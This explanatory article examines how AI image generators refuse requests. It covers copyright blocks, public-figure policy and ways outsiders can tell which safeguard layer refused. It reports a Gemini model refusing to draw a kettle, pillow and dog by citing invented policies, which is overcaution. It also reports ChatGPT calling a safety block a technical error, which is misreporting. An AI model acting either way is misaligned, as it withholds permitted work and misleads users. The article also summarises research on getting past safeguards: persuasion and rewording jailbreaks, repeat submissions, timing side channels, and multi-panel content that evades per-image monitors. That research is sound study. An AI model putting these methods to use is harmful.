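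DALL·E 3 refused far fewer prompts than Amazon's models but produced about as few recognisable results. About a fifth of its pictures contained something recognisable (18 out of every 89), compared with about half for Imagen 4. This may be because OpenAI rewrote prompts to make branded objects generic. Counting only refusals would miss most of that protection.

The companies also seem to have different priorities. The three strictest models refused only 1% to 2% of prompts for logos, compared with roughly 30% to 70% in the other categories, while DALL·E 3 refused logos more often than any other category, at 24%. Fame made less difference than the researchers expected. Very well-known subjects drew only 1.2 times as many refusals as less well-known ones. However, a language model chose the less well-known subjects, so few were truly obscure.

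### How Google came to refuse Disney characters

In December 2025 Disney demanded that Google stop letting its AI tools make pictures and videos of Disney characters. Android Authority's *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images* (2025) reported the demand on 11 December, the day Disney and OpenAI announced a licensing deal.

In a 32-page cease-and-desist letter, Disney accused Google of training models on Disney works without permission and of distributing copies of Disney characters to the public. It compared the service to a "virtual vending machine". According to NDTV's *Google AI Tools Deny Disney Character Prompts Following Copyright Dispute*, the letter included pictures of Darth Vader, Iron Man and Captain America that Google's tools had made from simple prompts. Google replied that it had a long-standing relationship with Disney, trained on public data from the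 open web, and gave copyright holders ways to control their content.

Journalists at Android Authority still got Disney characters from Gemini on 13 December and again on 23 December, but by February 2026 Gemini was refusing. Users saw a message that it couldn't make the picture "due to concerns from third-party content providers", with an invitation to edit the prompt.

Android Authority reported in *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* that Gemini refused both explicit and "subtle" requests for Disney characters. The article does not give the prompts, but if the subtle ones left out the characters' names, a simple blocklist would not have caught them. Gemini still drew Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal.

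Haughton, in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, found that Gemini refused to draw Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana but still drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck in scenes at Disney's parks. Expired copyright does not explain these exceptions, because Donald Duck, who first appeared in 1934, is still in copyright. Haughton could not tell whether Google was adding characters to the block gradually or its check was unreliable.

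Shrek is the most useful comparison because he, like Elsa, is a computer-animated film character in copyright, and a poster of either would do a child no harm. The difference is that Disney had threatened Google over its characters. Google has not published the details of the block, so it could have retrained the image model, but the message reads more like the result of a separate check. Such a check can block Elsa while leaving the model as able to draw her as it was in December. The teacher's lesson plan would not help, because Disney's objection has nothing to do with the poster's purpose.

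Hoag and colleagues tested Google's developer service the following month. Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of prompts in only one category, comic-book heroes and villains. Disney owns Marvel's heroes, so the block may have contributed to these refusals. But the category also included characters from DC Comics, which Disney does not own, and there is no earlier test to compare the results with.

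### What happened to OpenAI's licence

While Google was restricting Disney's characters, OpenAI was preparing to offer them. *Disney–OpenAI's Sora Deal* (Boult, 2026) described a three-year agreement covering more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, with their costumes, props and vehicles. Users would be able to put them in short Sora videos and ChatGPT still images. The licence excluded performers' likenesses and voices, so it might have allowed Iron Man in his armour but not the face of the actor who played him.

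A licence has no effect on refusals until the company changes its rules. Shortly after a deal licensing Disney's characters to OpenAI was announced, a writer asked ChatGPT for a picture of Disney's Snow White and mentioned the deal. ChatGPT replied that the deal did not give it permission to make new pictures of the characters for other people, according to MediaPost's *Snow White and the Seven Prompts*. The writer was right about the deal, but it had not yet taken effect. The requested picture was also unsuitable for young children, so ChatGPT might have refused anyway.

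The deal lasted about three months. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora, and Disney withdrew from the agreement and its planned $1 billion investment, according to Inverse's *Disney's Latest Non-Deal Could Signal A Major AI Vibe Shift*. In *Disney's $1B AI Deal Goes Bust as OpenAI Announces Sora Shutdown*, Flook quotes Disney as saying it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation. Most of the coverage was about Sora, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT ever offered the licensed still images.

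Disney is still open to fans making things with its characters. In August it agreed to put fan-made short videos from TikTok on Disney+ (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*).

By then Google was also seeking licences from Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and other studios, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood studios have sued over AI* (2026), but it had reached no agreement by the end of August. NBCUniversal said it was not in active talks. One person familiar with such deals put the average price at $40 million per character, or $4 billion for 100 characters. If Disney and Google agreed on a price, Gemini could start accepting requests for Elsa without any change to the image model.

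Other companies are waiting for the courts to decide what their image generators may draw. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, and Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they oppose Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case.

### The Gruffalo

Most artists have less influence than Disney. Axel Scheffler illustrated *The Gruffalo*, a British children's book about a monster, and has said he is seriously considering legal action over AI pictures of his characters. A journalist asked ChatGPT and Gemini to draw the characters for TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies* (November 2026). ChatGPT refused the request that named the Gruffalo, while Gemini drew him repeatedly.

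ChatGPT had been less strict a few weeks earlier. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Der Vater des Grüffelo überlegt Klage gegen KI-Firma*, the German newspaper *Die Zeit* found that when ChatGPT was asked for a "Grüffelo", the character's German name, it produced pictures closely resembling Scheffler's work within minutes. Scheffler said he was horrified and that the figure was clearly his.

The results may differ because OpenAI tightened its rules after the German story, or because a check recognised the English name but not the German one. The difference may also be chance, since chat models often answer borderline requests inconsistently. A few tests by journalists cannot show which explanation is right.

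Gemini was still drawing the Gruffalo nine months after it began refusing to draw Disney's Elsa. This suggests that Google had blocked particular owners' characters rather than everything in copyright, which would favour companies able to threaten an expensive lawsuit. Scheffler said he would prefer to go to court together with other artists. Penguin Random House has already sued OpenAI over another children's character, the little dragon Kokosnuss, alleging that ChatGPT makes pictures almost indistinguishable from the originals. OpenAI said it was examining the allegations and that it respects authors' rights.

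### The styles of living artists

Copyright generally protects particular works and characters, not an artist's style, so a company that refuses to imitate a style is often doing more than the law clearly requires.

When OpenAI released its 2025 image generator, it acknowledged that the model could imitate some artists if a prompt named them. It still made the generator refuse requests for a living artist's style, as it had with DALL·E 3. OpenAI called this a conservative approach while it learned how creative people used the product.

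The limit to living artists does not match copyright law either. The rule covers Scheffler but not Picasso, who died in 1973 and whose paintings will remain in copyright in much of Europe until the end of 2043. It would also cover a living artist who had put all their work in the public domain, unless OpenAI made an exception.

OpenAI did not specify which layer applies the rule. A blocklist could catch artists' names, but someone would have to keep it up to date. A chat model could recognise more names and perhaps a description of an artist's best-known work, but its training data might not include a recent death. Concept erasure could instead weaken the image model's ability to imitate the style. This would be harder to undo than a separate refusal, which OpenAI could drop at any time.

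### From a ban on public figures to an opt-out

OpenAI's rules on real people have changed more than its rules on artists. An early DALL·E policy, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), barred users from trying to create images of public figures, including celebrities, and from uploading pictures of anyone without that person's consent. OpenAI designed several of DALL·E 3's safeguards to enforce the ban on images of public figures.

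In March 2025 OpenAI began allowing pictures of adult public figures. It applied the same safeguards as for edits of uploaded photographs, so it still tried to block sexual or hateful pictures, for example. It continued to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were children, and it let adults opt out. A teacher who asked for a cartoon of a serving prime minister at Waterloo would probably have got a generic politician from DALL·E 3, but could now get the prime minister.

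Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the company's reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI wanted the same rules for everybody and did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection. An opt-out list would let people decide for themselves. OpenAI also mentioned benefits for education, history, satire and political speech in its system card.

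Jang argued more broadly that companies notice the harm a picture might do more readily than the harm of refusing to make it, because nobody sees the jokes, lessons and ideas that a cautious rule prevents. She also argued that a refusal can be insulting. An earlier model had refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or their eyes look more Asian, which implied that those features were offensive.

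The main weakness of an opt-out is that the person in the picture has to act. They have to know that the model can draw them and that the list exists, and by the time they find out, somebody may already have made the picture. One reader asked Jang in a reply about opt-outs for "normal" people. According to Jang's essay, anyone the models can depict can opt out, but the system card mentions only public figures.

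The service also has to recognise the people on the list. It can search the prompt for their names, but if the prompt only describes someone, it would have to identify their face in the finished picture. OpenAI's system card does not explain how the company does this.

Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards and thought this would be unfair to the staff who had worked on the policy. But the risk has grown since then. When OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, it warned that the model's greater realism could make it easier to create misleading pictures of real people, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 model for detailed, multi-image outputs*.

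YouTube, which Google owns, has offered studios and talent agencies a tool that finds AI-made videos using celebrities' faces or copyrighted material. The Los Angeles Times reported that some companies were wary because Google asked participants to give up their right to sue it.

The results from Hoag and colleagues fit OpenAI's change of policy. When a prompt described a celebrity without giving a name, DALL·E 3 produced a recognisable person about 2% of the time. GPT Image 1, from 2025, did so 10% to 16% of the time, depending on the kind of description. Part of the increase may come from the newer model being better at drawing faces, but an early trial had shown that DALL·E 3 could draw public figures too. OpenAI chose to withhold those pictures from users in 2023 and to allow many of them in 2025.

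## How can an outsider tell which part refused?

A teacher whose request for the Waterloo picture fails usually can't see which layer stopped it. Developers can often find out more, because their programs send requests through an interface (API) that returns error codes. These codes are the best evidence an outsider can get. The time a refusal takes is weaker evidence, and tests that repeat the request, change its context or send it by another route are weaker still. The chat model's own explanation is the weakest evidence.

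### Error codes

OpenAI's error for a blocked request can give the stage as "input", "output" or, in rare cases where the source of the block is hard to determine, "unknown". Black Forest Labs uses the status "Request Moderated" for a block before generation and "Content Moderated" for a block afterwards. Its sample responses give no category.

Google publishes a more detailed list for Gemini's image models, with codes that usually identify both the category and the stage. If a filter blocks the Waterloo prompt for violence, the code is 61493863. If the prompt passes and a filter blocks the finished picture for violence, the code is 56562880. A few codes are ambiguous. For example, 64151117, for a celebrity or a child, applies to both prompts and pictures.

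Google also distinguishes a filter's block from a model's refusal. When the model refuses, it usually replies in text, and the API gives the finish reason "STOP". When a filter blocks a finished picture, the finish reason is "IMAGE_SAFETY" or something similar.

A missing picture isn't always a safety refusal. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, a guide for app developers, includes one code for when a model should have made an image but didn't, and another for a "miscellaneous issue". In *DALL-E API*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum about refusals of innocent-looking prompts, a user quotes an even less informative error, with an empty message and code.

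Even a precise code rarely shows what kind of check made the decision. Both "input" and "output" can refer to OpenAI's reasoning monitor or to a classifier with a threshold. Google's "blocklist" code is unusual because it identifies the mechanism.

### How long the refusal takes

Software can check a word against a list in a fraction of a second, but drawing a picture takes several seconds or more. A very fast refusal therefore probably came before the image model ran, and a slow one may have come from a check on the finished picture.

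Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, used this idea to work out which layers DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 contained, because OpenAI had not published the details. Security researchers call this kind of clue a side channel, since it comes from how a system runs rather than from its answer.

For DALL·E 2, the researchers collected 25 words and names that the service always refused, and made a slightly altered version of each. The service refused the originals within 0.25 seconds. It also refused the altered versions, but took longer, and the times varied more. The researchers concluded that a blocklist caught the originals and a slower check caught the altered versions. They could not tell how the slower check worked.

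DALL·E 3 took at least 1.07 seconds to refuse a prompt, whereas DALL·E 2's fastest refusal took under 0.14 seconds. The extra time is consistent with a language model rewriting each prompt before any check saw it, although a slower first check would have the same effect. Across 3,329 requests to DALL·E 3's API, most refusals came within 5 seconds. A small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, just after the most common time for a finished picture, which suggests that a further check examined the pictures.

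ChatGPT's website accidentally provided better evidence by sending the user's browser information that never appeared on the screen, including when the rewriting finished and which error came back. In 362 harmless requests, rewriting almost always took less than 4.8 seconds and drawing took longer. Villa and colleagues then collected 40 errors. Those that mentioned "content policy" tended to arrive too early for a picture to exist, while those that mentioned an unspecified problem all arrived after 4.8 seconds. They inferred that the first kind came from a check on text and the second from a check on pictures. They reported the leak to OpenAI in October 2024.

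Outsiders can't apply these timings to today's services. Mediasat reports that Images 2.6 can draw a low-quality picture in six seconds, and that developers can now set how much it plans before drawing. According to OpenAI's guide to the previous version, a complex prompt may take up to two minutes. A slow refusal might also come from a model that spent a long time reasoning about the prompt. An outsider would first have to time many successful requests with the same settings.

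A service can also hide the timing clue. Villa and colleagues recommend that it record how long successful requests take, pick one of those times at random for each refusal, and wait that long before replying. Refusals would then take as long as pictures on average, whichever layer had refused.

### Did DALL·E 3 use the same filters as DALL·E 2?

To find out whether OpenAI had simply reused its old filters, Villa and colleagues sent both systems 84 prompts designed to test the safeguards.

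| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 refused | 11 | 18 |

DALL·E 3 rewrote prompts before generating images, so it and DALL·E 2 could have refused different prompts even if their filters were identical. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and sent them to DALL·E 2, which refused 23. They concluded that the filters were different.

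Chance may explain some of the 19 disagreements in the table, because DALL·E 3 sometimes gave different answers to identical prompts. The two systems also drew different pictures, so the same picture check could have blocked one picture and passed the other. The conclusion is still plausible, because DALL·E 2's fastest refusals point to a blocklist that ran before anything else, and DALL·E 3 showed no sign of one.

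The researchers also tested whether DALL·E 3 relied on the free classifier that OpenAI offers to developers. DALL·E 3 refused 344 (95%) of the 363 prompts that the classifier flagged and 1,308 (43%) of the 3,039 that it didn't. The classifier's standard verdict therefore didn't determine refusals by itself, but the higher refusal rate for flagged prompts suggests that DALL·E 3's own checks evidently reacted to much of the same content. The test cannot rule out that OpenAI used the same classifier with a different threshold, alongside other checks.

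### When the prompt changes and no error appears

Error codes and timing don't help when a service alters a request instead of refusing it. DALL·E 3's API returned the rewritten prompt with each picture, so Villa and colleagues could compare it with the original. They had OpenAI's classifier score both versions in 11 categories of harm, treated each set of scores as a vector, and measured how much its length changed:

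change = (‖rewritten‖ − ‖original‖) / ‖original‖

For example, if the length falls from 0.50 to 0.08, the change is −0.42 / 0.50, or −84%. The median change for the 33 accepted English prompts in the study was also −84%, so the language model had usually made the request much milder. Someone who sees only the picture cannot make this comparison.

### Repeating the request

If a service refuses a prompt on some attempts and accepts it on others, some part of the process involves chance. Villa and colleagues saw this with DALL·E 3 and attributed it to the language model that rewrote the prompts. But each attempt also produces a new picture, so a fixed check on finished pictures could also explain the varying results.

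The stage label can help narrow down which part refused. A classifier with a set threshold should always give the same answer to the same text. A developer can test for this by sending identical text several times. If no other model rewrites the text and the service blocks only some of the attempts at the input stage, the check is probably a model whose answers vary. The company might have changed a setting between attempts, so the test works best over a short period.

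Consistent refusals reveal less. A service that refuses a certain request 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of refusing it ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It would take about 300 refusals in a row to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true rate was above 99%.

A service might also store refused prompts and reject them again without running the other checks, a defence that Villa and colleagues recommend. Repeating a refused prompt would then test only whether the service had stored it. In a chat app, each attempt should start a new conversation, because DeVilling found that ChatGPT refused harmless requests after earlier refusals in the same conversation.

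### Changing the context

The teacher could send the same description of the battle with and without a sentence explaining that it is for a history lesson. If the version with the explanation succeeds more often, something in the service has responded to the extra words. One attempt at each version isn't enough, because if both had a 50% chance of refusal, the results would differ half the time by chance.

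A higher success rate also doesn't prove that a model considered the teacher's reason. The words "history lesson" might lower a text classifier's score, or lead the chat model to write a tamer prompt. A third version of the request could replace the reason with an equally long sentence unrelated to the purpose, such as one about the size of the classroom. If that version succeeds as often, the reason probably isn't what raises the success rate.

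Even if the user's explanation makes no difference, the check may still be a trained judgement. The monitor may never have received the explanation, or a model may have taken it into account and refused anyway.

### The app and the API

When ChatGPT refuses a request that the API accepts, the chat model is an obvious possible cause, because a developer can send a prompt through the API without using a chat model. That could help explain why DALL·E 3 refused more of *OVERT*'s harmless prompts in ChatGPT than through the API.

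Some users of a newer model, GPT Image 2, report the opposite. In *API Issue*, a developer asked the API for a picture of a goth-themed aerobics show and got an error that listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The developer had chosen the less restrictive moderation setting. ChatGPT drew the picture from the same text. Another user had also seen the API refuse requests that ChatGPT accepted, but a third, who used only the API, had not run into the problem.

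An extra layer of refusals in ChatGPT cannot explain why the API was stricter. The chat model may have rewritten the prompt in a way that produced a tamer picture, or the two services may have used different settings. In OpenAI's April test, thinking mode also produced far fewer forbidden pictures than instant mode, so a user who compares thinking mode in the app with an ordinary API request is changing the mode as well as the service. With only a few attempts, the difference could also be luck.

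Developers can make a fairer comparison by sending the same prompt through two OpenAI APIs, with the same image model and settings. The Image API sends the prompt to the image model, while the Responses API puts a chat model in front and lets it call the image model as a tool. If the results still differ over many attempts, the chat model is probably the cause, because it can refuse the prompt or rewrite it.

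### Why the chat model's explanation is weak evidence

A chat model that itself refuses a request has at least read it. If a later check blocks the picture, the chat model's only information about the block may be what the image tool sends back.

Villa and colleagues recorded the messages that DALL·E 3 sent to ChatGPT. One said the request had not followed the content policy and instructed ChatGPT to use the phrase "content policy" in its reply, but didn't identify the rule or the category. Another said only that DALL·E had experienced an error, and instructed ChatGPT to use the word "issues".

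The second message appeared with the late errors, which the researchers believe came from a check on finished pictures. If they are right, ChatGPT told users about a technical problem when a safety check had blocked the picture, and it had no way to detect the real cause. If it had added that the picture was too violent, that would have been a guess.

The researchers collected these messages in 2024, and OpenAI may now give the chat model more detail. No published study appears to have compared the reasons an image service gives with the layer that refused. The nearest evidence concerns text chatbots. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons different models gave for refusing, which varied considerably. GPT-4o usually gave no reason. In 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request, so the model wrote nothing. The study sorted the reasons by type, which doesn't show whether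 they were true.

### Reading the signs together

The table lists what each sign suggests and what else could cause it.

| Sign | Likely layer | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Written refusal with Google's "STOP" code | A model that writes text | A technical fault that the model mistakes for a policy problem |
| Error with the stage "input" | A check on the prompt or uploaded picture | Few, but the check may be fixed or a trained judgement |
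| Error with the stage "output" | A check on the finished picture | Few, but the check may be fixed or a trained judgement |
| Refusal much faster than any picture | A check before the image model | A stored answer from an earlier attempt |
| Refusal about as slow as a picture | A check on the finished picture | A busy server, or long reasoning about the prompt |
| Varying answers to identical requests | The chat model or prompt rewriting | A fixed check on pictures that differ each time |
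| More success, over many attempts, with an explanation | A trained judgement | A classifier that reacts to the added words |
| Refusal in the app but a picture from the API | The chat model | Different settings, modes or age limits |
| Picture with a requested detail missing | Prompt rewriting or safe completion | A mistake by the image model |

In March 2025, a developer asked an experimental Gemini model for a picture of a kettle. The model replied that this would break the policy on violence, because somebody could use a kettle as a weapon. It also refused to draw a pillow, citing child safety, and a dog, saying the picture might promote health advice. The developer described this on Google's forum in *Every image generation prompt to 2.0-flash-exp-image-generation*.

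The finish reason was "stop" and the refusal was in sentences, which according to the table suggests that a model that writes text refused, rather than a separate filter. The stated reasons don't help identify the cause. Google is very unlikely to have had rules against kettles, pillows and dogs. It is much more likely that something prevented the model from drawing anything and it made up a policy to fit each request. A forum reply suggested that the developer had used the wrong command, but another user had the same trouble with different commands, and nobody in the discussion confirmed the cause.

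The second example is harder to diagnose. In *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, a user of Google's tools describes an app that turns a picture of a fictional character into a sheet showing the character from four sides. The app had made more than 300 sheets, and about 95% of the pictures worked. One picture, of a woman in ordinary clothes, failed every time with the code "IMAGE_OTHER". Two of the user's other apps, which gave the model different instructions, accepted the same picture.

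The user had added a button that sent errors to an AI model for analysis. The analysis of this error attributed it to a safety filter blocking a finished image, and suggested that the character might resemble a celebrity or that the clothes might be too tight. Google's reference describes the code only as a miscellaneous issue, so the analysis was far more specific than the evidence. An earlier analysis had attributed a failure to a character's name, but removing the name hadn't helped.

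The repeated failures suggest that chance wasn't the main cause. The other apps succeeded, so the picture alone wasn't enough to cause a refusal, but some combination of the picture and the instructions was. A check on the input or the result could have reacted to that combination, or the image model might have failed at the task. The table doesn't show which of these happened, and a user who assumed that a safety rule was responsible might waste hours rewording a harmless request.

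More testing would not always settle the matter. One service might block every prompt about wounded soldiers with a classifier and a threshold, while another uses a language model that has thoroughly learned a policy with no exceptions. Both would refuse the teacher at the input stage every time, whether or not the prompt mentioned the history lesson. If they also took about the same time, outsiders could not tell the fixed check from the trained judgement. Because the policy has no exceptions, they could not test a request that it allows only in certain contexts, which might otherwise reveal the difference. Outsiders know that a language model now makes OpenAI's first policy check because the company described it in a system card.

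## Can a user talk the system into it?

People who talk about arguing past a refusal may mean giving true context, making a false claim, disguising the request, or sending it again unchanged.

A user can give true context, as the history teacher does by explaining that the Waterloo picture is for a lesson. A user can also make a false claim, like a bully who gives the same explanation but wants the picture to frighten a classmate. Others disguise the request by wording it so that a check doesn't recognise what the picture will show. Someone who sends the same words six times may also get the picture, without really arguing.

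True context about a request helps only if some layer of the system receives it and the policy gives it weight. A false claim works under the same conditions, because the service usually has only the user's word. A teacher and a bully can send identical messages, and no model can tell from the message alone which of them sent it. Disguising a request works when a layer misjudges it. Users can also succeed by repeating a request if some part of the process involves chance.

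### Which layers can take a reason into account?

| Layer | What it receives | Can a reason change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The prompt | No, because the listed word is still there |
| Fingerprint matching | An uploaded picture | No |
| Text classifier | The prompt | Only if the extra words happen to change the score |
| Image classifier | An uploaded or finished picture | No |
| Chat model | The conversation | Yes |
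| Policy check by a language model | The request, perhaps with some of the conversation | Yes, if the policy has exceptions |
| Reasoning monitor, before drawing | Text and pictures sent to the image tool | Yes, if that text includes the reason |
| Reasoning monitor, after drawing | The finished picture, perhaps with the prompt | Possibly |

The user's words can matter even when the request is mainly about a photograph. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together to detect malicious edits. A portrait and the instruction "add bruises" might each look harmless, but together they could be a request for a first-aid poster or an attempt to humiliate someone. An explanation from the user might help a model decide which it is, but a classifier that receives only the portrait has no information about the user's purpose.

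A reason can also reach every layer, be true and relevant, and still make no difference. According to *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, OpenAI's 2022 rules for DALL·E 2 barred uploads of realistic faces even when the person had consented, so a signed consent form would not have helped.

### Persuasion experiments on chat models

Most research on persuading AI systems concerns chat models that answer in text. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeals, endorsements by authorities, threats and misrepresentation. They then trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using each technique.

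In the first experiment, researchers sent 33,600 rewritten versions of 42 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model blocked the plain requests, but some rewritten versions succeeded in each of the 14 categories of harm. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories. Threats generally worked less well.

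A second experiment, which produced the study's best-known figure, tested 50 harmful requests on five models. When one technique failed, the software tried the next in a new conversation, and a run through all 40 techniques counted as one trial. Within ten trials, at least 92% of the requests succeeded against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2 were much more resistant, and none of the requests succeeded against them within three trials.

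The 92% figure measures persistence as well as persuasion, because ten trials allow up to 400 attempts at each request. If every attempt had an independent 0.63% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0063)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The real chance per attempt was evidently higher, since 88% of the requests succeeded against GPT-4 within three trials. But the 92% doesn't mean a single persuasive message would usually have worked.

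These models are now old, but one defence that Zeng and colleagues tested is relevant to image services. When they paraphrased each persuasive request before GPT-4 received it, the success rate over ten trials fell from 92% to 60%. Image services often rewrite prompts already, which might remove some of the persuasion before the request reaches a later check, but might also remove the teacher's genuine explanation.

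### Testing persuasion against a matched control

A simpler way to measure persuasion is to send two versions of a request that differ only in the persuasive element. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Call Me A Jerk* with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested seven principles of persuasion made famous by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors. Across 28,000 conversations, they asked the model either to insult the user or to help make a regulated drug. It complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

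The researchers then ran a larger study on three newer models that reason before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, used only requests for help making regulated substances. They tested every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times:

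3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

Another language model rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings agreed well with those of two human raters. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. The table gives the results for each principle.

| Principle | Idea behind it | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|
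| Authority | People defer to experts | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | People try to act consistently with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | People help those who praise them | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | People value what may soon be unavailable | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | People do what others do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | People favour members of their own group | 23% | 45% |

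Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. In one of the largest, an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*.

In the table's control column, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% without any persuasion, a wider gap than any of the seven principles produced. The controls used different scenarios, so the setting of a request evidently mattered a great deal too. This is one reason not to treat the table as a ranking of techniques. Meincke and colleagues also caution that the effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle.

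Few of these appeals gave the models a good reason to help. Praising a model doesn't make drug instructions safer, so a careful judge would ignore it. The models sometimes recognised the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up". But the appeals still had an effect on average. A model that responds to praise as well as to relevant facts may give the teacher the right answer for the wrong reason.

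The increase was about 16 percentage points, compared with almost 39 in the earlier study. Newer models may be harder to sway, as Knowledge at Wharton concludes from this, but the two studies also used different tasks. The earlier average included both requests to insult somebody and requests for help with a controlled drug, and it is easier to get a model to insult somebody.

The researchers also chose substances for which the models refused some requests and complied with others. This left room to measure a change in either direction, but the result may not apply to requests that a model always refuses. All three models were small members of their product families, so larger ones might behave differently.

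### Would persuasion work on an image service?

All of these experiments tested text output. Once a chat model writes out forbidden instructions, the user has them unless another check blocks them, but when it agrees to draw a picture, the picture still has to be generated.

No published experiment appears to test the seven principles on an image service with matched controls. The closest evidence concerns conversation history. In the 2026 text study, the commitment principle, which relied on the model's earlier agreement to an easier request, had the largest effect. DeVilling found something like the reverse for pictures when ChatGPT refused two requests and then went on to refuse harmless ones. A chat model may tend to keep agreeing or refusing once it has started. But DeVilling could not tell whether the chat model caused the later refusals, so the two results may have different causes.

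Over a long conversation, a user can also produce something harmful without persuading the system to make a forbidden picture. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes how several generated pictures can together convey a hateful meaning when none of them is unsafe by itself. A comic strip might show a village, a failed harvest, a family at prayer and an angry crowd. Each panel could be acceptable, while the whole strip implies that the family's religion caused the harvest to fail. A monitor that checks one picture at a time could apply its policy correctly to all four and still miss the hateful message.

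There is more evidence about disguised requests. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that people could get past several image generators' safeguards without technical skill by reframing forbidden requests in plain language. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) found that rewording also made OpenAI's gpt-image-2 more likely to return pictures with the same harmful message.

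Xu and colleagues also studied why wording might matter by looking inside an open language model. They found 13 cases in which the model refused a direct request but not a reworded one with the same meaning. When they replaced some of the model's internal signals for the reworded request with those from the direct one, it refused in 12 of them. This suggests that a model can represent what a message means without fully activating whatever normally leads it to refuse. The study used a text model and a small, selected set of cases, so it doesn't establish what happens inside OpenAI's image service.

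When a disguised request succeeds, the system has failed to apply its rule. The user gave it no reason to make an exception, so the result is not evidence that the system accepts good reasons.

### Sending the same request again

Xu and colleagues also resubmitted, unchanged, 300 requests for which gpt-image-2 had returned no picture. The model returned pictures for 49 of them, or 16.3%. An evaluation found that 46 of those pictures endorsed the statement in the original request, so most were not harmless substitutes.

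The 16.3% chance of success on a new attempt is an average across refused requests, some of which may be borderline and others almost certain to fail. The two invented groups of requests below would both have a success rate of about 16.3% after one new attempt, but very different rates after five.

| Group | Success on one new attempt | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 16.3% chance | 16.3% | 59% |
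| A third have a 49% chance and the rest have none | 16.3% | 32% |

The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities or identify the layer that changed its answer.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports a less systematic example. Researchers at Mindgard, an AI security company, found a prompt that led the chatbot Grok to make prohibited pictures. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

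Providers can respond to repeated attempts by looking at a user's behaviour over time. A request may have a small chance of succeeding on each attempt, but an account that sends it hundreds of times is easier to notice. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers and sometimes suspends accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse.

### If persuasion worked, how many more pictures would users see?

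A later check could limit the effect of persuasion. Suppose that a chat model accepts 30% of forbidden requests, that persuasion raises this to 70%, and that every accepted request leads to a forbidden picture. If a later check catches 87% of those pictures, about 4% of forbidden requests would succeed without persuasion and about 9% with it. OpenAI measured a catch rate of 87.3% for its picture check in the instant mode of Images 2.0. The 30% and 70% are invented, though they resemble the results of the 2025 text study.

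Forbidden pictures shown = share accepted × share missed

Without persuasion: 0.30 × 0.13 = 0.039, or about 4%

With persuasion: 0.70 × 0.13 = 0.091, or about 9%

The check reduces the increase from 40 percentage points to about 5, but persuasion still multiplies the number of forbidden pictures by 2.3. A more accurate check would lower the totals with and without persuasion but not change the ratio between them. With the 2026 compliance rates of 35.3% and 51.3%, the share shown would rise from about 4.6% to 6.7%.

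The calculation assumes that the later check catches 87% of forbidden pictures whether or not the user persuaded the chat model. This may not be true, because the additional requests might be the most blatant ones, which the chat model would normally refuse and a picture check would easily recognise. If the check caught 95% of the additional pictures, the total would be about 6% instead of 9%.

The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. If the chat model passed the persuasive wording on to the reasoning monitor, it might sway both. If the later check then caught only 70% of the additional pictures, the total would be about 16%. Or the chat model might agree to the request but write a milder prompt, so many of the pictures wouldn't be forbidden.

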